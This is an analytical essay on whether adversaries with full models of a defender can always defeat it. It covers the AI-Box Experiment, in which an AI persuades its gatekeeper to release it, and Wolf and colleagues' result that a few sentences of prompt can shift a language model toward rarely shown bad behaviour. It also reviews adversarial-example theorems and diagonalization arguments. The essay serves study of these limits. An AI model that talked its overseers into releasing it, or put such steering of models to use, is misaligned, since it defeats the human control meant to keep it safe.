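# Whether any fixed decision policy can survive an adversary who has a full model of the defender

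## What it means to know a defender's policy and to defeat it

A decision policy is a rule that maps everything a person or system has received so far to what it does next. A full model of a policy is a description exact enough to compute its response to any input. An adversary with such a model can test inputs in private and send only one that works. This section asks whether that adversary can always find an input that makes a fixed policy fail. Computer scientists who study algorithms under attack have met versions of this question, and so have people who worry that a very capable AI system could talk a person into almost anything.

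The best-known form of the question concerns persuasion. In 2002 Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on the risks of AI, published rules for a role-playing test called the AI-Box Experiment. One person plays an AI far more intelligent than any human, sealed in hardware and able to communicate only by text. Another plays the gatekeeper, who has sole power to let it out. In the dialogue that introduces the test, a sceptic insists that "I can always just say no", and the reply is that the AI "would make you want to let it out". Yudkowsky had already played the AI twice, for stakes of $10 and $20, and he reports winning in a later essay, *Shut up and do the impossible*. The evidence is thin because the players kept the conversations secret, and Yudkowsky himself calls the results strictly anecdotal. He also had no simulation of his opponents, so the games are only loosely relevant to what an adversary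 would gain from a full model of the defender.

In forum discussions of superhuman persuasion, some argue that a persuader who can simulate its target faithfully can test many arguments on the simulation, then keep and improve those that come closest to working, which makes persuasion an optimization problem. Doubters answer that the great persuaders of history relied on group pressure and physical presence as much as on words. In a thread that trevor1, a pseudonymous user, started on the Effective Altruism Forum, one participant objected that a computer has only finite time to search and must rely on "an unavoidably imperfect model of the target person". Assuming that the adversary has a full model removes the objection about imperfect models, but the adversary may still lack the time to find an argument that works.

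Attacks on machine-learning models are a loose precedent. *The White-Box Adversarial Data Stream Model* (Ajtai, Braverman and colleagues, 2022) cites a 2017 Google Brain competition in which many of the most successful attacks used the target model's own parameters to search for a damaging input close to an ordinary one. People may or may not be vulnerable in the same way.

### The game and the gatekeeper

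In its simplest form, the game has a single exchange. The adversary, who knows the defender's policy *f*, chooses an input *x*, and the defender responds with *f*(*x*).

Take a gatekeeper who reads a message and then either opens a gate or keeps it closed, and who should open it only for good reasons. Call *G* the set of messages that do give a good reason, judged by the gatekeeper's own standard. The gatekeeper can go wrong by keeping the gate closed on a message in *G*, or by opening it for a message outside *G*. All the messages on which it goes wrong, in either way, form the error set of the policy:

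*E*(*f*) = {*x* in *G* with *f*(*x*) = closed} together with {*x* outside *G* with *f*(*x*) = open}.

If the adversary wants the gate open, the defeating inputs are the messages outside *G* for which the gate opens. These are only part of the error set. Because this definition relies on the gatekeeper's own standard, an adversary who gets the gate opened by showing good evidence of a fire behind it has got what it wanted but has not defeated the gatekeeper. Yudkowsky instead counts any voluntary release in his test as a win for the AI, whatever the reason.

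In a longer exchange, the definition of a policy must account for earlier messages, because the response to the fifth may depend on the first four. *On the Power of Randomization in Online Algorithms* (Ben-David, Borodin and colleagues, 1994) does this for online algorithms, which must answer each request before they see the next. It defines a deterministic algorithm as a sequence of functions *g*₁, *g*₂, and so on, where *gᵢ* takes the first *i* requests and returns the *i*-th answer. A deterministic policy in this sense can still adapt. A gatekeeper who learns from experience, or who grows suspicious after the third message, has a fixed deterministic policy as long as the same history always leads to the same response.

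A randomized policy also depends on chance draws, which the literature calls coins. Ben-David and colleagues treat a randomized algorithm as a probability distribution over deterministic ones, so the gatekeeper picks a complete rulebook at random and then follows it. The same message may defeat some rulebooks and fail against others, so an input's success against a randomized policy has to be described as a probability.

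### Four levels of knowledge

How much the adversary gains from "knowing the defender" depends on what that knowledge includes. Suppose the gatekeeper has ten control questions and time to check the answer to only one. Messengers with a good reason can answer all ten truthfully. A liar can fake a convincing answer to only one question, which they choose before sending the message. The gatekeeper picks the question to check at random, either by rolling a die after the message arrives or by drawing a card in the morning and using that question all day. The table gives the liar's chance of getting in with a single message.

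| What the adversary knows | Question drawn after the message arrives | Question drawn in the morning |
|---|---|---|
| The program (the ten questions and the method of drawing) | 1 in 10 | 1 in 10 |
| The program and the defender's current state | 1 in 10 | certain |
| The program, the state and all past coins | 1 in 10 | certain |
| All of these and the future coins | certain | certain |

The morning card shows why state needs its own row. Once the gatekeeper has drawn it, the policy is deterministic for the rest of the day to anyone who can see the card. The same thing happens in streaming algorithms, which read a long run of data once and keep a running estimate in a small memory. *The Adversarial Robustness of Sketching and Streaming Algorithms* (Woodruff and Zhou, 2026) describes a classic streaming algorithm that estimates the squared length of a vector. It draws a random list of plus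 and minus signs at the start, multiplies each entry of the data by its sign, adds up the results and squares the total. If the data is chosen without regard to the signs, the average of this estimate over all possible lists is exactly the squared length. But an adversary who sees that the signs are +, −, −, + can send the data (1, −1, −1, 1), for which the true squared length is 4 and the estimate is 16. With a million entries, the same method makes the estimate a million times too large. An adversary who knew only that the signs would be random could not have matched the data to them.

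Knowing past coins can improve the adversary's predictions only if it can't see the whole state, meaning everything from the past that can affect later responses. For example, if a gatekeeper draws questions from a shuffled deck of ten without replacing them, an adversary that saw the first nine can predict the last, even if it never saw the deck.

Ajtai and colleagues make the boundary between past and future random bits precise in what they call the white-box game. In each round, the adversary sees all of the program's earlier states and random bits, but it must choose its next input before the program draws the new bits it uses to respond. The adversary sees those bits after the response. Woodruff and Zhou contrast this adversary with a black-box one, which sees only the program's outputs and has to infer the rest.

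Ben-David and colleagues classify adversaries differently. Their oblivious adversary knows the program and must fix all its requests in advance, which matches the first row of the table. Their strongest, the adaptive offline adversary, chooses each request based on earlier answers and settles its own costs at the end, with hindsight. By definition, each request is a function of past answers only, so this adversary does not know the random number generator's future output, though popular summaries sometimes say it does.

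In ordinary discussions of persuasion, a full model of a person usually means their program (how they reason) and their current state (what they now remember, believe and feel). These discussions seldom mention randomness, so in effect they assume that the person and the simulation would always respond alike. For a deterministic defender, the program and state are enough to predict every response. Ben-David and colleagues note that adaptive adversaries have no extra power against deterministic algorithms, because the adversary can foresee every answer anyway. Against a randomized defender, the same model gives only the probability of each response, and whether this protects the defender depends on the value of randomizing.

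### Who chooses first

Two claims about defeat sound alike and differ a great deal:

- For every policy there is an input that defeats it.
- There is an input that defeats every policy.

*No Universally Compelling Arguments* (Yudkowsky, 2008) gives a simple reason to think that no argument persuades every mind. For any physical system that assents to an argument at some moment, an engineer could build a near copy with a small added mechanism that switches the output to dissent. Yudkowsky concludes that compulsion "is a property of minds that process arguments". This rules out a universal input, one that works on every mind, but not an input tailored to a particular mind. The engineer designs the copy after seeing the argument, which does not protect an existing mind from a persuader who can simulate it and choose an argument to suit it.

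A similar difference came up in the forum thread. trevor1 had proposed that some combination of about 50 to 200 words would convince more than 30% of people that wild animal welfare is really important, and that a superintelligence could generate it. One reply doubted that a single standard message could do much better than the most influential tweets already do, but thought that 50 to 100 words written for one particular person might change the course of that person's life. Neither offered evidence. But in the second proposal each message has to work on only one person, and a model of the target matters more.

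It is also easy to confuse a fixed policy with a fixed action. A gatekeeper who announces "I will open at noon, whatever anyone sends" has fixed an action. One who announces "I will open if the message contains a valid order" has fixed a policy, and still gets to look at the message before acting. To see what this is worth, score a right response as 1 and a wrong one as 0, write *u*(*x*, *a*) for the score when action *a* meets message *x*, and let the adversary be content with any error at all. If the gatekeeper must announce an action, the adversary answers "open" with a bad message and "closed" with a good one, so the best score the gatekeeper can guarantee is

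max over *a* of min over *x* of *u*(*x*, *a*) = 0.

If the gatekeeper may announce any policy it likes, it can choose one that gives the right response to each message, and then

max over *f* of min over *x* of *u*(*x*, *f*(*x*)) = 1.

The adversary gains nothing from knowing everything about that second gatekeeper, because the error set is empty. So the order of moves does not by itself guarantee the defender's defeat. Anyone who argues that defeat is unavoidable must also explain why real policies cannot respond correctly to everything. For example, the defender may have too little time, or may be unable to tell a good reason from a convincing imitation.

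### The gatekeeper who never opens

A gatekeeper who keeps the gate closed whatever the message says needs no skill to avoid defeat. No message will open the gate, so an adversary with a perfect simulation of the gatekeeper can only confirm that there is no defeating input. A forum reader whom Yudkowsky quotes in *Shut up and do the impossible* had this policy in mind for the AI-Box Experiment. He would type "No" every few minutes for two hours while reading other web pages.

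Yudkowsky's protocol rules out looking at other web pages, because the gatekeeper has to stay engaged with the conversation for the agreed time. It does allow "simple refusal to be convinced", so a gatekeeper may read every word and still say no to all of it. But the protocol can't give the gatekeeper the ability to keep refusing. A policy is what the defender would in fact do after each history, whereas a firm resolution never to open is a state of mind that some message might change. The sceptic in the 2002 dialogue believes that his resolution is his policy, and his opponent disagrees.

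"Every policy has a defeating input" is therefore false as it stands, and the claim becomes interesting only for responsive policies, those that change the decision for at least some good reasons. (Some responsive policies survive full knowledge as well, but they need more than stubbornness.)

Under the definitions above, the error set of the never-open policy is the whole of *G*, because the policy ignores every good reason to open. As a rough calculation, suppose that *g* good messages arrive each year and that missing one does harm *m*. A responsive gatekeeper handles those correctly but also opens for *d* defeating messages a year, each of which does harm *h*. Never opening is the better policy only if *g* × *m* is less than *d* × *h*. If each missed emergency does a harm of 1, and the responsive gatekeeper makes one wrongful opening a year with a harm of 50, then never opening is better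 when there are ten emergencies a year but worse when there are a hundred.

In the AI-Box case, a gatekeeper who refuses every argument defeats most of the purpose of the arrangement. The sceptic's original plan was to keep the AI sealed "until we were convinced it was safe", and a gatekeeper whom nothing can convince will never release it. In other cases, refusing loses almost nothing. The participant who doubted the persuader's model in trevor1's thread was sure that an AI could get him to buy a $50 product, but could see no way for it to make him commit violence against a loved one. He may be wrong about himself, but a flat refusal to commit such violence would make him ignore very few good reasons, while a doctor or a judge who treated evidence the same way could not do the job.

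## Why defeating inputs tend to exist

A gatekeeper that never makes mistakes is safe even from an adversary with a full model of it, but most real policies make at least a few. Researchers who study machine-learning classifiers have proved several theorems showing that, under certain assumptions, almost every ordinary input is close to one that causes an error, even when that kind of error is rare. Where those assumptions hold, a defender can't rely on the messages that trigger mistakes being too rare and strange to pass off as ordinary.

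The theorems grew out of work on adversarial examples, which are inputs that someone has altered slightly so that a classifier (a program that assigns each input to a category) gets them wrong. The alteration to a photograph can be too faint for a person to see. An adversary who can make only small changes to an ordinary input has less freedom than one who can send the gatekeeper any message.

### Almost every point is near a small set

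Defeating inputs tend to exist because of what mathematicians call concentration of measure. In many high-dimensional spaces, a set that holds even a modest share of the probability lies close to almost every point. This is counterintuitive because a town that covers one percent of a country is far from most of it.

Suppose each input is a list of 10,000 numbers drawn independently from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The length of the list (the square root of the sum of its squares) is nearly always close to √10,000 = 100, and two inputs are typically about 141 apart. Let *E* be any error set with a probability of 1%, and let *Eₜ* be the set of all inputs within a distance *t* of *E*. How large must *t* be before *Eₜ* contains half of all inputs?

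The Gaussian isoperimetric inequality gives the answer. Among all sets of a given probability, the one that gains least when it grows outward by a distance *t* is a half-space, meaning everything on one side of a flat cut. One half-space with a probability of 1% is the set of inputs whose first number exceeds 2.33, because a standard normal number exceeds 2.33 about one time in a hundred. Growing it by *t* moves the cut from 2.33 to 2.33 − *t*. Write Φ(*z*) for the probability that a standard normal number is below *z*. Every other set of probability 1% grows at least as much as the half-space, so

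P(*Eₜ*) ≥ Φ(*t* − 2.33).

At *t* = 2.33, the right-hand side is Φ(0), which is one half. At least half of all inputs therefore lie within about 2.33 units of an error, a small distance compared with the typical input length of 100. At *t* = 4.65, the share is at least about 99%.

The inequality does not include the number of dimensions, so the distance stays at 2.33 while the length of a typical input grows with the square root of the dimension. The distance is therefore small compared with a typical input in high dimensions, but large in one dimension, where a typical input has a length of about 1. Making the policy more accurate increases the distance only slowly. It rises to about 4.75 if the error probability is one in a million, and to about 6 if it is one in a billion. An adversary who cares only about wrongful openings can replace the 1% with the probability of a wrongful opening and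 repeat the calculation.

A rough intuition is that the distance from an input to *E* depends a little on each of many independent numbers. Fluctuations in these numbers largely cancel out, so the distance hardly varies from one input to the next. Since it is zero for one input in a hundred, it can't be large for most of the others.

### The inevitability theorems

Gilmer, Metz and colleagues (2018), in *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples*, studied the effect on an artificial problem in which a classifier has to tell which of two concentric spheres, of radius 1 and 1.3, a point lies on. They prove that if the classifier errs on a fraction μ of the inner sphere, the average distance from a point on that sphere to the nearest error is at most about Φ⁻¹(1 − μ)/√*n*, where *n* is the number of dimensions and Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of Φ. With 10,000 dimensions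 and 1% errors, this bound is about 0.0233. Scaling the sphere up to a radius of 100 makes it 2.33, the same as the Gaussian figure.

They also trained networks on the problem in 500 dimensions. One was trained on 50 million points and made no mistakes on 20 million new ones. A search along the inner sphere still found errors, at an average distance of 0.18 from randomly chosen points. For comparison, the closest pair among 10,000 random points on that sphere was 1.25 apart. In networks of very different sizes, errors were about as far away as theory allows for each network's error rate.

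This theorem does not apply to a perfect classifier, and one exists for the spheres because it only has to measure a point's length. Gilmer and colleagues obtained one by training a simple network, with a structure suited to the problem, on as many points as it needed. When they trained the same network on only a million points, its error rate was too low to detect by sampling, yet most of its 500 learned coefficients were wrong and it had adversarial examples. *A Spectral View of Adversarially Robust Features* (2018) describes another method that needs only a modest amount of training data to make almost no errors on this problem, with or without an adversary. So even a tiny error set can make a policy for the spheres vulnerable, but a policy need not have one.

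*The Curse of Concentration in Robust Learning* (2018) extends the argument from spheres to any space with strong concentration. Suppose a classifier errs with probability α. The chance that a random input lies within a distance ε of an error is at least the smallest probability that any set of probability at least α can have after it is expanded by ε. The Gaussian calculation above is one case of this bound.

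A different theorem does without an error set. Shafahi, Huang and colleagues (2018), in *Are Adversarial Examples Inevitable?*, consider inputs made of *n* numbers between 0 and 1, such as the brightness values of an image, so that each input is a point in an *n*-dimensional cube. They make three assumptions:

- The inputs of each class *c* have a probability density that never exceeds some finite value *U*. A class spread evenly over the whole cube has *U* = 1.
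- The classifier gives a label to every point of the cube.
- The label *c* covers at most half of the cube's volume.

Then a random input from class *c* is either already misclassified or lies within a distance ε of a point with a different label, with a probability of at least

1 − *U* e^(−πε²) / (2πε).

(The theorem as printed has 2π in the exponent. Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control of Adversarial Examples*, correct it from the original proof.)

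The proof is easiest to follow for a sphere. Points without the label *c* fill at least half of the space. By an isoperimetric inequality like the one above, expanding that set outward by ε covers nearly the whole space. An input of class *c* is safe only if it lies in the small region that remains, and the share of the class there is at most the region's volume times the class's maximum density. For a class spread evenly over a 10,000-dimensional cube with a diagonal of 100, ε = 1 leaves less than 1% of inputs safe.

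The result depends on the assumption that every point gets a label. A classifier that is allowed to answer "don't know" can avoid the result by labeling only a small region, but Shafahi and colleagues point out that the adversary could then push good inputs into the "don't know" region. The gatekeeper has the same problem if it answers "don't know" by staying closed.

*Adversarial vulnerability for any classifier* (Fawzi, Fawzi and Fawzi, 2018) assumes instead that a function generates each image from a list of *d* standard normal numbers, much as some image generators do, and that moving the list by one unit moves the image by at most *L* units. For any classifier that gives no label to more than half of the generated images, more than 80% of them lie within 2*L* of an image with a different label. After a suitable rescaling, the average length of an image is at least √(*d* − 1), so a change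 of 2*L* is small relative to the image when *d* is large and *L* is not.

They also show that two classifiers that seldom disagree share most of their weak points, meaning that a single small change to an input alters both their answers. This suggests that an adversary with a full model of one defender could learn something about another who reasons similarly, though it falls well short of showing that one input could defeat every policy.

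These theorems establish that a nearby error exists but do not locate it. *Computational Concentration of Measure* (2019) shows that an adversary can find one in time polynomial in the input's size, provided the input's coordinates are independent and the error probability is not negligible.

### Prompts that bring out a rare behaviour

For text, Wolf, Avnery and colleagues (2023), in *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models*, use the length of a prompt where the geometric theorems use distance. They treat a language model as a probability distribution over text and give every sentence a score between −1 and +1 for some behaviour, such as politeness. They then assume that the model's distribution P is a mixture of an ill-behaved component P₋ and a well-behaved one P₊:

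P = αP₋ + (1 − α)P₊.

The weight α can be tiny but must not be zero. The ill-behaved component, P₋, must keep an average score of at most γ, a negative number, after any prompt. It must also be distinguishable from the other component, P₊, which means that in text P₋ generates, each further sentence must raise the logarithm of the ratio of P₋'s probability to P₊'s by more than β on average.

Under these assumptions, for any ε above zero there is a prompt of

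(1/β) × (log(1/α) + log(1/ε) + log 4)

sentences after which the model's average score is below γ + ε. A longer prompt therefore brings the model as close as the adversary likes to the behaviour of P₋.

The mechanism is Bayes' rule. Before any prompt, the odds that the text comes from P₋ are about α. Each prompt sentence typical of P₋ multiplies these odds by roughly e^β, so they become even after about log(1/α)/β sentences. From then on the model continues the text much as P₋ would. Because the formula is logarithmic in α, suppressing a behaviour gives little protection. Wolf and colleagues estimated log(1/α) at 18 to 30 and β at 5 to 20 for LLaMA-family models. With log(1/α) = 20 (α of about two in a billion), β = 5 and ε = 0.1, the formula gives just under five sentences. Making α another thousand times smaller would add about one and a half sentences.

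They tested the mechanism on Llama 2, a model Meta released in 2023. Nobody can extract the components of a real model, so they trained a copy to show an undesired behaviour and used it in place of P₋. The original model began to show the behaviour after about three sentences of text from the copy, close to the number predicted from their fitted values. A standard prompt meant to keep the model well behaved delayed this by about one sentence. The experiment covers two behaviours in one family of models that newer ones have since replaced, and it uses a stand-in for the component whose existence is in question.

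The claim in the paper's abstract is broader than the theorem. It covers any behaviour that the model has a finite probability of showing, but a non-zero probability is not sufficient. If a model produces a bad sentence one time in a million, at random, whatever came before, no prompt can make bad sentences more likely. The theorem does not apply to this model because it contains no component that behaves badly on every sentence. The probability of *k* bad sentences in a row is one in a million to the power *k*, which eventually falls below any fixed weight α that such a component could have. A defender has to worry about a rare but persistent pattern of behaviour that the right context can switch on.

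It is also unclear how far this carries over to a human gatekeeper. The prompt works because a language model continues the text it is given, so the adversary's sentences count as evidence about what kind of text it is. People don't normally take a stranger's letter as evidence about their own character, although the belief that you can draw out another side of a person by talking to it is similar.

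### Whether real data are spread out

The geometric theorems need data that are spread widely over the space, which is a stricter requirement than it sounds. In a unit cube with 10,000 dimensions, a class that fills a smaller cube with half the side length has a density of 2^10,000. For that class, the formula of Shafahi and colleagues gives no guarantee until the perturbation size ε reaches about 47. A perturbation that large could cross nearly the whole class, whose diagonal is 50.

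In *Empirically Measuring Concentration*, Mahloujifar, Zhang and colleagues (2019) tried to measure how much vulnerability concentration forces on real image collections. They searched for regions that contain a given share of the images and take in as few additional images as possible when expanded by the permitted change. If such a region exists, concentration alone does not rule out a classifier whose errors all fall inside it. The table compares the regions they found with classifiers that other researchers had trained to resist attack. MNIST contains handwritten digits, and CIFAR-10 contains small colour photographs in ten categories.

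| Images and permitted change | Region found: share before and after growing | Trained classifier: errors without and with an attack |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST, each pixel by up to 0.3 | 1.35% → 8.28% | 1.20% → 10.70% |
| MNIST, total distance of up to 1.5 | 1.08% → 2.12% | 1.00% → 20.00% |
| CIFAR-10, each pixel by up to 8/255 | 14.22% → 29.21% | 12.70% → 52.96% |

In the top row, the classifier is already close to the best that concentration allows. In the other two rows it is far worse, so something else must cause most of its weakness on MNIST under the second kind of change and much of its weakness on CIFAR-10. Gilmer and colleagues had found a similar gap on MNIST. They constructed an error set with a probability of 1% whose average distance from the images was 6.59, whereas an ordinary network made slightly fewer errors, but their average distance was only 1.3. In both studies the favourable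 error region is a mathematical construction, and training a classifier to confine its errors to that region may be very hard or impossible.

*Adversarial Examples Might be Avoidable* (Pal, Sulam and Vidal, 2023) proves that a robust classifier can exist only if at least one class has almost all its probability in a region whose volume shrinks exponentially with the number of dimensions. The paper calls this concentration of the data, which is confusing because concentration of measure relies on data that are spread out. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues use a clearer term, "localized".

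Pal and colleagues show that a robust classifier exists if each class is packed into a region and the regions are far enough apart. The separation is needed because two classes might otherwise be packed into the same place. The classifier assigns each class's label to its region and to everything within the permitted distance of it, so an input from the region keeps the right label after any permitted change. In their example, one class is crowded so densely around a point on a sphere that the bound of Shafahi and colleagues becomes vacuous, and a single flat cut separates the class robustly from the rest. They also cite human vision as evidence that natural images allow robust classification. This is a reasonable argument, though people's robustness to faint changes in pixels is little evidence of their robustness to words.

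Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues tested these conditions in 2026 on photographs of vegetable seeds and food, and on AI-generated images. For each class they estimated the volume of a box around all its images. On a scale where the whole cube has side 1, the average side of the box for a class of seeds was about 0.45 for images of 32 by 32 pixels and about 0.05 for 96 by 96. The values are rough because they had to add flipped, rotated and otherwise altered copies to get enough images. This hardly affects the conclusion, because the bound on the probability of an adversarial example came out below zero and is therefore uninformative.

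When researchers attacked 192 trained networks, larger images were easier to attack, although their tighter packing might suggest the opposite. For the network that resisted best on most sizes of seed image, the average squared change per pixel needed to fool it on 90% of images fell by about four fifths between 64 and 400 pixels a side. An adversary who wanted a particular wrong answer needed only a slightly larger change than one who would accept any wrong answer, and the difference shrank as the images grew. The researchers acknowledge that it remains open whether the cause lies in the geometry, the data or the design of neural networks.

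An older experiment suggests that training is part of the cause. Shafahi and colleagues enlarged MNIST digits by replacing each pixel with a block of identical ones, and proved that this leaves the fundamental limit unchanged apart from scale. But ordinary networks became easier to fool on the enlarged digits, whereas networks trained on adversarial examples followed the predicted scaling. CIFAR-10 photographs were also far easier to attack than enlarged digits with almost the same number of dimensions. This fits the theory, because the photographs vary more and are probably less tightly packed.

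Together, the measurements weaken the claim that geometry makes adversarial examples inevitable for real images. This gives the defender little practical help, because the networks still fail. No one knows whether the classes of natural images are separated widely enough for the positive theorem of Pal and colleagues to apply. Shafahi and colleagues call the question of inevitability "ill-posed" because the answer depends on the data, the adversary's strength and the measure of distance.

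### What distance between two arguments could mean

In the work on images, a small distance represents a change that should not matter. A photograph of a dog with faint noise added is still a photograph of a dog. Arguments have no equally obvious measure of distance, and what the theorems would mean for a listener depends on which measure is chosen.

The simplest way to measure a change to a text is to count the changed words. One version of Shafahi and colleagues' theorem covers adversaries who may change only *k* of the *n* coordinates, but by any amount. They succeed with probability at least 1 − 2*U* e^(−*k*²/*n*). For evenly spread data, this is at least 96% when the adversary changes 20 coordinates out of 100, or 200 out of 10,000, so a longer input can be defeated by changing a smaller fraction of it. A few edits on each page of a long document would be enough if words behaved like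 independent coordinates, but they don't, because almost all random strings of words are gibberish and real messages occupy a minute part of the space.

Word counts also don't measure differences in meaning. "This is not a drill" and "this is a drill" differ by one word, but a gatekeeper who opens the gate for the first message and keeps it closed for the second has made no error. Any change of label counts in the theorems of Shafahi and Fawzi and their colleagues, including a correct one, so the theorems apply even to a perfect classifier.

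Fawzi and colleagues suggest comparing two images by the hidden factors that generated them, such as the objects and the lighting, rather than pixel by pixel. This measure is closer to meaning, and their bound holds for it without any assumption of smoothness. For an argument, the factors might be its claims, their order, its tone and the apparent honesty of the speaker. A gatekeeper who opens the gate because of a warmer tone, with the evidence unchanged, has probably made a mistake, whereas opening it because of a new claim may be right. A useful distance for a listener would therefore assign small values to changes in tone and large values to changes in evidence.

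Such a distance is hard to reconcile with concentration of measure. The Gaussian calculation works for any set of probability 1%, so it can apply to the set *G* of messages that give a good reason as well as to the error set. If 1% of messages belong to *G*, at least half of all messages lie within 2.33 units of a message in *G*. Small steps then change the correct answer as easily as they reach an error, so two messages that are close together may deserve different responses. If instead the distance keeps good and bad messages well apart, and neither kind is very rare, the messages can't be spread out in the way the theorems require. Pal and colleagues' construction then provides a robust policy in principle, although the gatekeeper may have no practical way to compute it.

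A defeating message's distance from ordinary messages matters only when something limits the persuader to messages that resemble ordinary ones, such as a filter or a listener who grows suspicious of anything odd. A persuader who may send anything needs just one defeating message, however strange. The results of Gilmer and colleagues and their generalization assume that some errors already exist. They explain why a defender can't easily keep those errors far from ordinary inputs, but not why a responsive policy must have errors at all.

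## Diagonalization arguments and their limits

Diagonalization is a method of proof that uses a program's own output to construct a case on which that output is wrong. Unlike the geometric theorems, it does not assume that the defender already makes some errors. The adversary runs a copy of the defender, reads the response, and arranges the facts to make that response wrong. For some tasks, this defeats every deterministic program the adversary can run. The method usually doesn't apply to persuasion, because it requires the adversary to set the facts after reading the response, and the facts a persuader argues about are mostly settled before it speaks.

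Suppose a message tells the gatekeeper that there is a fire behind the gate. The gatekeeper can't see behind the gate, and the adversary can light a fire there or not. The adversary proceeds as follows:

1. It writes the message and runs its copy of the gatekeeper on it.
2. If the copy opens the gate, the adversary lights no fire. If the copy keeps the gate closed, the adversary lights one.
3. It sends the message.

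The real gatekeeper responds as the copy did, so it either opens the gate for a false alarm or keeps it closed during a fire. A cleverer gatekeeper does no better, because the adversary still sees the copy's response before deciding whether there will be a fire.

Douglas Hofstadter's dialogue *Contracrostipunctus*, in *Gödel, Escher, Bach* (1979), gives a comic version of the argument. The Crab buys a record player that can supposedly reproduce any sound. The Tortoise gets the design from the manufacturer, works out which sounds would shake the machine to pieces, and brings the Crab a record of them. The Crab buys a more expensive player, and a new record breaks that one too. A low-fidelity player would survive, but only because it can't reproduce the dangerous sounds, just as the gatekeeper who never opens survives by ignoring even good reasons to open. Finally the Crab orders a machine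 that scans each record and rebuilds itself before playing anything dangerous. The Tortoise hints that this one has a weakness too, presumably because he can also send for its design, which includes the scanner and the rules for rebuilding.

### A sequence that defeats a given predictor

The story takes for granted that every faithful record player has a record that breaks it. For programs that make predictions, the equivalent claim is a theorem. Legg (2006), in *Is there an Elegant Universal Theory of Prediction?*, considers programs that read any finite string of bits, always halt, and output a guess at the next bit. He proves that for every such predictor *p* there is a computable sequence ω = *x*₁*x*₂*x*₃… on which *p* guesses wrong at every step, and that

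*K*(ω) ≤ *K*(*p*) + *c*.

Here *K*(ω) is the length of the shortest program that generates the sequence, *K*(*p*) is the length of the shortest program that makes the same predictions as *p*, and *c* is a constant that does not depend on the predictor.

The proof builds the sequence one bit at a time. Run *p* on the empty string and let *x*₁ be the opposite of its guess. Run *p* on *x*₁ and let *x*₂ be the opposite of that guess, and so on:

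*x*ₙ₊₁ = 1 − *p*(*x*₁…*x*ₙ).

Since *p* always halts, a program can carry out every step, so the sequence is computable, and *p* is wrong about each bit by construction. To bound the complexity, we can start with the shortest program that makes the same predictions as *p* and add instructions to run it on the bits so far, output the opposite of its prediction, and repeat. These instructions have length *c* and are the same for every predictor. The combined program generates ω, so the shortest program for ω can't be longer.

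As an example, take a predictor that guesses whichever bit has been more common so far, and guesses 0 when there is a tie.

| Bits so far | Guess | Next bit |
|---|---|---|
| none | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 10 | 0 | 1 |
| 101 | 1 | 0 |
| 1010 | 0 | 1 |
| 10101 | 1 | 0 |

The predictor gets all six bits of 101010 wrong and will get every later bit wrong too, even though the pattern is simple. A second predictor that starts with 0 and then guesses the opposite of the last bit is right from the second bit onward. But the same construction yields 111111 against the second predictor, which gets every bit wrong, while the first predictor makes only one mistake on that sequence.

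A third predictor could follow whichever of the two has made fewer mistakes so far, preferring the first when they are tied. It soon predicts both of those sequences correctly. The sequence that defeats it begins 100111, which has no obvious pattern.

Legg proves a general version of this. If a predictor eventually learns every sequence of complexity up to *n*, its own complexity must be at least about *n*. Otherwise the sequence that defeats it, which is hardly more complex than the predictor, would be among those it is supposed to learn. He also shows that a predictor only slightly more complex than *n* can learn all these sequences. A complex enough defender can therefore handle any sufficiently simple opponent. But an adversary with a full model doesn't have to be simple, because it can use the defender's whole program.

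Every predictor has a sequence that defeats it, but that sequence depends on the predictor. Legg's first lemma is that some predictor gets every bit of a given computable sequence right, because a program can generate the sequence and output the next bit. So no single computable sequence defeats every predictor.

The philosopher Hilary Putnam used a related argument in 1963 against Rudolf Carnap's attempt to find a formal logic of induction. Sterkenburg (2026), in *Solomonoff Induction*, gives a version for predictors that state probabilities. At each step, the adversary picks a bit to which the predictor gave a probability of one half or less. The predictor then never settles on the right answers, even though a program generates the sequence, so no computable predictor can learn every computable sequence. According to *A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction* (2022), Oakes published a similar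 result in statistics in 1985.

In 1964, Ray Solomonoff proposed a predictor that escapes diagonalization but that no program can run. It is a weighted average of all computable predictors that gives more weight to those that have done well so far. Sterkenburg scores it by adding up −log₂ of the probability it gave to each bit that occurred. On any sequence, its total exceeds that of a computable predictor with starting weight *w* by at most −log₂ *w*. For a weight of one in a thousand, the excess is at most about 10, however long the sequence runs. Diagonalization fails against the average only because the adversary can't compute it, and the defender can't compute it either.

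Randomizing gives a defender more practical help. If the predictor randomizes, Legg's adversary estimates the probability of each guess and outputs the bit the predictor is less likely to guess. This limits the predictor to being right about half the time, the best it could do in matching pennies, whereas a deterministic predictor would always be wrong.

### When the defender does the opposite

A defender can use the same device. Scriven (1965), in *An Essential Unpredictability in Human Behavior*, imagines someone who cares more about proving a predictor wrong than about which option they get. Choosing at random among *n* options gives the predictor a 1 in *n* chance of being right. But someone who knows what information the predictor has, and has time to do the calculation, can work out the prediction and choose something else, so the predictor has no chance of being right.

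Scriven concludes that such a person is unpredictable in principle. Suppose that the predictor's information is true and implies that the person will choose option A. The person has the same information, draws the same conclusion, and chooses option B, which contradicts the assumption that the information was true. Scriven contrasts this with forecasts that turn out wrong only because someone announces them. A forecaster can still make those by keeping them secret, but he argues that the prediction about this person cannot be made even in secret.

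*Scriven on Human Unpredictability* (Lewis and Richardson, 1966) calls the two parties the predictor and the avoider, and explains why the predictor can't succeed by working out its prediction and then reversing it. However many times the predictor reverses itself, the avoider duplicates the final prediction and violates it.

Lewis and Richardson's own objection is that Scriven assumes, without argument, that two requirements on computing power can be met at once. The predictor must have enough power to finish its calculation, because the failure of an underpowered predictor would not show that prediction is impossible in principle. The avoider must have enough power to duplicate the predictor's work. How much power each needs depends on how much the other calculates. Lewis and Richardson call the assumption that both can have enough the Compatibility Premise.

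They illustrate it with two diagrams. In both, a point's height represents how much calculation the predictor can do, and its distance to the right represents how much the avoider can do. One region contains the points where the predictor can do enough calculation to finish, and another contains the points where the avoider can. In the first diagram, which represents Scriven's assumption, the regions overlap in the upper right, so both parties finish if both are powerful enough. In the second, the regions never overlap, so wherever one party finishes, the other runs out of time. Between the regions, neither finishes.

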